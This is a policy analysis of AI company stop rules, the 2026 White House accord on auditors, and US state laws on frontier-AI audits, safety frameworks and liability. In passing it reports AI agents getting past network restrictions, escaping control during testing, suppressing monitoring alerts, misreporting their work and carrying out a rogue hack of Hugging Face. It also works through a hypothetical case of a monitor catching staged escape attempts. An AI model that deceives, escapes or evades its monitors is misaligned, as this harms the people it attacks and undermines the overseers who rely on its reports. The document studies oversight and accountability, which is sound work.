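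OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company's own tests stopping a release. OpenAI had already trained the model and planned its launch. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the same day.

Outsiders cannot tell how badly GPT-6.1 failed. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not name them. Without the scores and the limits, outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a firm standard or made a judgement that might have gone the other way at a calmer time.

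The company had other reasons to be careful. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is also a bad product, because a customer who asks it to tidy a database, for example, needs to know what it deleted.

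OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further with reinforcement learning and use the result in later versions of GPT-6, while GPT-6 Astra remained available. Less than three months later, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear how much of GPT-6.1 went into the new model, or whether the new model passed the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had failed. The cancellation therefore looks more like a delay to fix the model than a decision to give up a dangerous ability.

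### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Semafor described the purpose of the change as avoiding a slowdown in development. The safety argument for such a change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve very little. If a less careful competitor continues, the dangerous ability still becomes available, and the company that stopped has less money for safety research and less influence over the rest of the industry. The old promise may also have been hard to believe, because few people could be sure that Anthropic would pause while competitors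 were close, and a promise that a company does not expect to keep is worse than an honest statement of its limits.

One objection is that the new condition is least likely to be met when a pause matters most. Suppose two companies are a month apart and both find that their next models are too dangerous for their present safeguards. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, even if each would prefer that they both stop. If both had adopted the old wording, both would have stopped. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, although it cannot see its competitors' unreleased models.

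Stelling and colleagues had warned about this before version 3.0 appeared. They found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and they argued that this could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's clause on competitors carries a similar danger, but it applies only after another company has developed or released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's wording, as reported, could release it from its promise because of close competition alone. Anthropic's score of 34%, the highest in their study, was for its earlier policy.

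In August, the two companies acted contrary to their reputations. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, and it pointed to a 186-page risk report. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes an Axios article that described OpenAI as the first to blink. A detailed report gives outsiders more to check than a promise does, but they cannot learn from it what finding would make the company stop.

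Anthropic's conduct was more cautious than that argument suggests. In April, two months after weakening its promise to pause, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The company still showed restraint after the change in wording, but employees, customers and officials could no longer point to the stronger promise if it decided to go ahead.

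### When stopping costs more

The events of 2026 should make people less cynical about company stop rules. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned launch while its main competitor was releasing new models, and no public order forced it to. These losses are hard to explain as publicity, because each announcement drew attention to a failure in OpenAI's own systems or models.

The evidence is weaker for a model that works well for its customers but endangers other people. GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly at being a trustworthy product, and the training pauses followed security failures that could have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. The closest example of the harder case is GPT-6 Astra, which was extremely capable, followed restrictions well in OpenAI's tests, and mainly endangered people who run networks. OpenAI released it 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical. The safeguards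 may well have justified that decision, but OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the model, judged the result and stood to profit from the sale.

A longer pause would also be harder to sustain than those OpenAI has tried. A company loses some research time in 11 days, but over a year it could lose customers, staff and investors to competitors, and its leaders would have a strong reason to conclude that the original rule had been too strict. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had gone public, their shareholders would also ask when the pause would end.

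Companies could make their rules harder to abandon while keeping the power to change them. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker with no clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. A company could publish its reasons for weakening a rule and wait, for example, 90 days before the change took effect. It could also bar itself from applying the weaker rule to any model it was already testing, so that its leaders could not clear a model by changing the rule it had failed.

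This would not solve the problem of two companies that will each stop only if the other does. OpenAI has said that it will work with other developers on shared standards. It also wants compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models then improve more slowly. Each company would lose less by stopping under a shared rule, if it could check whether the others had stopped too.

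## Outside auditors: the White House accord and the state audit laws

Outside auditors could do some of that checking. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would hire one. Illinois has required annual audits from 2028, and California has passed two laws about the auditors. None of these arrangements gives an auditor the power to stop a release.

### The accord of 29 September

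President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The text is about a page long and commits the companies to four layers of control:

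- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The risks include hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models getting into computer systems in ways nobody planned.
- An internal team: its members check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
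- A board committee: independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with the problems in them.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar layers, as National Law Review points out. But the accord names no regulator or penalty, sets no standards for choosing auditors, and does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, and the accord raises the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

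Officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place, all by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, a looser commitment than the others.

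The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards. This may not matter much, since an auditor needs some weeks to learn how a company works. It would matter if the auditor helped write the standards, because it would later be judging its own work.

### A bad report on its way to the board

Suppose one of these companies plans to release a model in six weeks. Its auditor stages 40 attempts by an AI agent to leave its test environment, and the company's monitoring system catches 26. The company had told its directors that the system caught nearly everything.

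The company could have avoided this result by limiting the audit to products already on sale. The audit would then have left out training, when an OpenAI agent got past the network restrictions in September. Such a limit would be hard to reconcile with the accord, whose controls cover training as well as deployment, but nobody outside the company is responsible for objecting.

Once the auditor has the result, managers can dispute it. They might argue, perhaps rightly, that the staged breaches were unrealistic. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers a similar case in which a developer presses an evaluator to narrow a serious finding. She warns that even a good repair process can fail if the report has already understated the risk.

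If the auditor holds firm, the report should reach the internal team and the board committee. The team must make sure staff fix the monitoring system, but the accord sets no deadline, so the team could record the repair as under way while the launch went ahead. The committee has a better chance of delaying the launch, because directors outrank the managers who planned it. But the accord gives directors no instructions for a serious problem that remains on launch day, so they could accept a promise to finish the repair afterwards. OpenAI already had a board committee that could review safety decisions, so the main change there may be that the committee receives an outsider's report.

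The directors could easily be the only people who see the report, because the accord doesn't require the company to show it to the government, its customers or the public. The accord also sets no limit on risk, so the auditor can establish that the system missed 14 of 40 breaches, but somebody else must judge whether the model is too dangerous to release with monitoring that poor.

Existing law might still force the company to hand over the report. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of several leading AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The law firm expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony. If the imaginary company had told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the report would be good evidence of deception.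 A company that said nothing about its audit would be safer, so the threat of an FTC case may mostly discourage companies from talking about their audits.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the task force's announcement on 4 October, the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

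### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more demanding promise to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem while the company was still training a model, whereas an auditor who visits once a year would usually find out after the release.

The evaluators' usefulness will depend on what they can see, what they can publish, and what happens when they object. The clearest guide to Anthropic's thinking is a legislative proposal it published in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, quotes the proposal at length. Under the proposal, each large developer would have to work with at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would get the developer's most capable models, the uncensored version of its latest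 risk report, and reasonable answers to relevant questions.

The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report. The review would cover the quality of the analysis, whether the company had good reasons for removing material from the public version, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's risk estimate. Evaluators could not reveal trade secrets or matters of national security, but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

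The freedom to publish a disagreement is probably the most valuable of these rights. An evaluator might be unable to describe a security flaw without helping attackers, but could still say publicly that the company had rated the risk too low. Customers and officials would then know to ask questions. By contrast, the auditor in the accord has no stated right to publish anything.

The evaluator in Anthropic's proposal could object to a release but could not block it. Dario Amodei wanted officials to have the power to block releases, under a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. It is unclear whether the September promises give embedded evaluators all the access and publication rights in the June proposal. As long as the promises are voluntary, a company can also end the arrangement, so evaluators have the same reason to be tactful as the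 government institutes do.

This kind of access seems to help. In October, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that outsiders who could use only the finished product would have struggled to find.

### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the developers it covers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already placed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require such an audit. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar apart from the audit requirement.

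The law starts to apply on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). It covers developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any important departures and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the people who carried it out. The lead auditor must sign the report.

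An unfavorable report would reach more people in Illinois than under the accord. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency can obtain the full report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. The developer might write a flattering summary, but officials could compare it with the full report. The law also penalizes violations, so an auditor's evidence of one could lead to a case against the developer.

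But the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) welcomes the move from self-reporting to independent verification, but an auditor can check only whether a company has kept its promises. If a framework requires a developer to delay any model that fails a certain test, an auditor can easily tell whether the developer released one anyway. If the developer promised only that it "may consider" a delay, as Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks, it could release a dangerous model without breaking any promise and still receive a good audit report.

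An annual audit is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI alone released at least three new models in the second half of 2026. An auditor reporting the following spring would describe decisions about models that customers had mostly stopped using. The report could still improve the next decision, especially if it exposed a habit such as skipping tests before a deadline. The public would rely more on transparency reports, which the developer writes itself, to learn about a particular model before its release. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists these reports among the law's other requirements.

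### The reward that California dropped

Under an early draft of California's SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications whose risks they considered acceptable.

A certified developer would have gained a safe harbour, legal protection for a company that has followed a stated procedure. If someone sued it over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care. The person suing could still have won by proving that the developer had been careless.

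The private body could also have withdrawn certification from a model that no longer met its requirements. The draft did not make certification a condition of sale, so the developer could have kept the model on the market, but it would have lost the presumption for later injuries. If a model lost its certificate on 1 April, for example, the presumption would still have applied in a lawsuit over an injury in March, but not in one over an injury in May.

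This would have been a real consequence short of a ban, but it had two serious weaknesses. Developers could have chosen the most lenient private body, whose judgement would have made it harder for an injured person to win a case. The threat of losing the presumption would also have been weakest for the worst disasters, because a company that could never pay for all the damage has little reason to worry about a slightly weaker defence in court.

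Legislators dropped the presumption. The version before the Assembly committee in July 2026 instead called for a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for the legal minimum and a more demanding one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. The commission and its standards were later dropped too.

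Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

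The signed law greatly weakens the original reward. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited it under one of the standards identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can consider the audit but does not have to presume anything from it. This may add little, since many judges would probably have considered the audit relevant anyway.

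An audit could also hurt the developer that paid for it. A favourable report would help show that the developer had been careful, but a damning one might help the injured person show that the developer knew about the danger. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has a good reason not to order one, and SB 813 lets it go without an audit.

Under the signed law, an auditor can lose its designation, but a dangerous model has no certificate to revoke, because the state does not certify models or authorise anyone else to do so. When the agency writes its rules for suspending or ending a designation, it must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. These rules might prevent some misleading reports, but they impose no consequences on a developer that ignores an accurate report.

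### Choosing, paying and replacing the auditor

Under the accord and in Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. SB 813 allows a designated auditor to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to please the company, which decides whether to hire it again the next year.

California's other new law, AB 1405, has more detailed rules on independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not have financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. It also may not judge work that it did for the developer, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a responsible job at the developer in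 the area under audit.

The rules are weaker for people moving the other way, from auditor to developer. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Someone who hoped to join the developer could write a lenient report and apply once the audit ended. But few people understand these systems, and some of them would refuse to become auditors if a long ban closed off their best job prospects.

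Neither California law restricts a developer's freedom to change auditors after a bad report. American companies with publicly traded shares must disclose when they replace their financial auditor and describe recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI would add little burden and help officials and investors notice when a company was seeking a more favorable opinion. In Illinois, the Attorney General would still have any report obtained before a developer changed auditors, but the developer might hope for a better one the following year.

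Under AB 1405, the audit report also goes to the developer, and the auditor does not have to give it to the state. The report must list the problems the auditor found, suggest repairs where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access. Disclosing those gaps would make it harder for the imaginary company's managers to mistake a narrow audit for a broad one, but the public might never see the report.

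Under AB 1405, the state mainly oversees the auditors. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry or refer the matter to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report that their firm is breaking the auditing rules. It does not protect an employee whose only complaint is that the developer is ignoring a sound report, though other whistleblower laws might.

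The registry may get little use at first. In July the Assembly committee noted that California had never required independent AI audits by law. An earlier draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have required them every year, but the final version did not. Auditors working only on Illinois compliance appear to fall outside the registry, because registrants must list the California laws under which they conduct audits. The accord's auditors have no official supervisor.

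In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would combine these pieces. A federal centre would license and discipline auditors, but models would not need a licence. Large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor twice a year. The centre would receive the results and could refer them to the Attorney General.

### Private firms or government testers

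The best argument for private auditors is that they may be able to hire enough experts more easily than the government can. A private firm can pay more than a public agency and grow quickly when companies release more models. National Law Review adds that detailed government rules could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them might last longer. Private auditors would also be less exposed to the kind of political dispute that led to Collin Burns's removal from CAISI within a week.

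For now, however, there are few experts to draw on. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the present AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", citing a lack of standards and resources. These groups represent companies that would rather not be audited, but the complaint is plausible. If only a few firms can do the work, the state will hesitate to remove one from a registry, and a developer that wants a stricter auditor may not find one.

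Desai recommends minimum qualifications, accreditation where appropriate and independent review of auditors' work. These measures would probably bring more business to firms like Schellman, which she runs and which sells accredited AI assurance services. Her main criticism of the accord, that it does not define independence or specify who qualifies as an auditor, is correct and can be checked against the text. Her view of how much accreditation would help is less reliable, since an accredited firm can also lose a client by writing a harsh report.

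Anthropic's June proposal addresses this more directly by suggesting government funding, or a pool of money from several sources, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The American nuclear industry already pays for its own inspectors collectively. With pooled funding, a developer could not punish an evaluator simply by hiring another. Developers might still press for more lenient evaluations if they controlled the pool together, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators and set their budget.

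Even a fully independent auditor can only report what it finds. The Assembly committee recalls an audit of American Airlines' booking system, which other airlines also used in the 1980s. The auditors found that the system put American's own flights at the top of the search results, even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president did not deny this and argued that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. It took government regulations to deal with the bias.

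## State laws that make published safety promises binding

In 2025, California passed a law that requires AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write and publish, and New York and Illinois have since adapted it. The state can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes false statements about it. When audits begin in Illinois, auditors will check whether developers have kept their promises. Officials don't have to decide in advance how dangerous a model may be, which avoids one of the main problems with licensing, but each developer decides how much to promise.

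### What the two laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) shares much of its wording with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

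Both laws cover developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to write and follow a safety framework. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about new models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

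A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A model that only makes a human hacker more effective may therefore fall outside the definition.

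The framework must explain how the developer sets and tests its risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It does not have to include any particular limit, or a promise to hold back a model that exceeds one. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details, but it must justify the removals and keep the full version for five years.

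The laws differ more on reporting and enforcement:

| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
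| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

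This protection matters because SB 53 does not require an audit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If managers hide a bad test result, an employee who knows about it may be the state's best source of information.

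### The release ban that New York removed

Sources disagree on whether New York forbids releasing an unreasonably risky model. JD Supra describes a ban on deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a lawyer who considered such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

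Both descriptions fit the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. But she had made her signature conditional on changes, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments repealed and replaced the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed the release ban, and the new text contains no equivalent. The amendments also removed the annual audit and the whistleblower section.

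Some of the confusion comes from outdated copies of the law. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still shows the original $10 million penalty, but the official version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), sets the maximum for a first violation at $1 million.

The amended law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

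### Breaking a promise or changing it first

Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release a model that takes over a simulated company network, without human help, in more than 20% of attempts. In February 2027 a new model succeeds in 45 of 100 attempts. The developer releases it on 1 March anyway.

California and New York could both sue the company for breaching its framework. They might also have a second claim over its transparency report. Leaving out the result would be a failure to publish a compliant document, and claiming that the model had met the framework's limit would be a false statement. Both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, but managers who had seen the 45% result could hardly use that defence. A company that admitted the breach would face only the first claim.

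The penalty clauses in these laws provide for monetary penalties but do not authorise a court to order the model off the market. To get such an order, the state would need another law. In California, it could argue that the company had deceived its customers in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute that also allows courts to order changes in business practices.

Suppose the company changes its framework first. It sees the result on 20 February, raises the limit from 20% to 50% on 25 February, and releases the model on 1 March. Both laws give it 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could wait until 27 March, nearly four weeks after the release. A state could argue that the published 20% limit still applied on 1 March, but neither law clearly settles this. A careful company would avoid the argument by publishing the new limit before the release.

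If it did, the claim for breach would largely disappear, because 45% is below the new limit. The state could still sue over a false statement if, for example, the company justified the change with new research while internal messages showed that managers only wanted to launch before a competitor. Customers who signed a contract because of the old limit might also say the company misled them. The change would weaken a negligence claim least, because the company would still have known about the test result when it released the model.

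SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause. The law does not forbid such changes, but it could make a company's own restrictions on them enforceable. A developer's framework must describe how the developer updates it. If the framework promised a 90-day wait before any weaker limit took effect, California could sue the company for skipping the wait, though the law does not require anyone to make that promise.

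The state and OpenAI may also disagree over which of the company's two documents is binding, the Preparedness Framework or the newer Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that both count. OpenAI could reply that it published only the newer document to comply with the law.

### The penalty and a month's sales

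A company counts as a large developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Even for the smallest such company, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals less than 18 hours of revenue.

In the first version of the example, suppose the company also lies in its transparency report. California could seek up to $2 million for the two violations. New York could seek up to $4 million if the court counted the false statement as a later violation. The total of $6 million would be about 14% of the month's sales. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, it would be less than 0.2% of a month's revenue, or about 80 minutes' worth.

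These comparisons make the penalties look slightly weaker than they are, because revenue is not profit and the new model might bring in only part of it. A lawsuit would also be expensive and embarrassing. But a company that expected the new model to do well could easily afford the maximum penalty. New York's original penalties of $10 million and $30 million would have been much harder for the smallest company to ignore, because together they nearly equal a month of its revenue.

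If a court counted each day on the market as a separate violation, California's penalty for breaking the framework could reach $31 million after a month. The penalty clauses don't specify whether a court may count this way.

### SB 53's first year

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026). The study describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments choose stricter rules. California still has to work out which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The study recommends building up the field of independent testing and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

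The study's summary mentions no penalties or lawsuits under SB 53. Its contributors know the subject well, but several have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the study, now works at OpenAI. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce annual summaries of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

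Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack apparently caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour clearly increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to produce it.

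In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request was significant because SB 53 lets developers decide how closely to monitor a model during training.

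California then sued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then filed the suit on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

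The state's accusations still resemble the broken promise in the example. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it closely monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own internal policies. It allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

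According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified. It also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. These are good points about its conduct after July, but they do not address the claim that it misled people beforehand.

The state can seek more under the older laws than under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state is also seeking monitoring, secure test environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). At that rate, 400 violations would match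 SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, and a court that counted each misled customer as a violation could reach a far larger total.

SB 53 explicitly leaves these other remedies in place. It could also supply evidence in a similar case, because the state could compare what a company did with the specific promises in its published framework and transparency report.

### Federal law on deceptive claims

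Federal law could also override the state laws. Cooley noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to do this, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. The federal ban on deceptive business practices would still apply to AI companies.

The FTC, which enforces that ban, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. In the example, the FTC could argue that customers had relied on the promise not to release a model above 20%. It would find it harder to show that a general statement about taking safety seriously was deceptive.

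An FTC official confirmed in September 2026 that the agency was investigating leading AI companies. The investigation seems to be at an early stage. It is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the FTC can close it without bringing a case.

Even a successful case would probably not bring a large fine at first. The FTC normally can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of the general ban on deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court limited its power to recover money for customers. The FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In data security cases, these orders have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. A similar order could require an AI company to accept an outside auditor that it couldn't freely dismiss.

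### When an ignored test becomes evidence

Negligence law, by contrast, compensates people for harm. Suppose that in April a criminal tells the model from the example to attack hospitals and leaves it running. The model shuts down one hospital's network for a week, and the hospital loses $60 million. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss.

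The test result would be valuable evidence of carelessness. It would show that the developer knew the model could take over networks by itself, and the original 20% limit would show that the developer had considered this too dangerous. Raising the limit to 50% five days after the test could make the company look worse, unless it had a good technical reason. In California, a jury can also award punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded other people's safety in an especially blameworthy way.

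The 20% limit would not settle the case, however. Courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to set low standards. The hospital might also argue that breaking SB 53 was itself evidence of negligence. But if the company had changed its framework properly, it might not have broken the law.

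Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. The developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded with a competitor's model, much as Anthropic argued that other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report on Fable 5. It could also blame the criminal, or the hospital for failing to install security updates. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. It gives injured people no right to sue over a breach of the Act itself, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

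A $60 million claim would deter the smallest company that counts as a large developer much more than a $1 million penalty would. But the hospital can sue only after the attack, and people with small losses may not find a lawsuit worth the cost. Negligence law therefore helps prevent a dangerous release mainly when the company expects to be sued afterward.

### Whether liability discourages testing

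A company that tests its model creates evidence that could later hurt it in court. If the company never runs the network test, the hospital's lawyers cannot produce the 45% result and might not even know that the model was dangerous.

California's lawsuit may give companies a reason to publish less about AI risks, because it uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint cites an October report that OpenAI's agents could suppress monitoring alerts, a later research report that more capable models become harder to supervise, and nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

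Stopping testing altogether would still be risky. In a negligence case, a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have discovered, and the hospital could point out that competitors had tested for the same danger. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results for each new model. Liability seems more likely to change how companies test than to make them stop. They might choose easier tests, write vaguer limits, or have lawyers commission the work to try to keep the results confidential.

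A safe harbour could reduce this problem by protecting a company that looks for danger and responds properly. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can waive much of the penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days, and corrects it. Its policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

For AI, the state could promise not to penalise a company over a bad result if the company reported it within 15 days and held back the model until repairs brought the result under the limit. In the example, the company would lose this protection by releasing the model on 1 March. The rule would also have to use the limit in force when the test began, or the company could qualify by raising the limit from 20% to 50%.

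Existing law limits the use of repairs as evidence more than it limits the use of test results. American courts generally do not let an injured person use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, because allowing it would discourage repairs. SB 53 keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks out of public records but does not stop the Attorney General from using them in a lawsuit.

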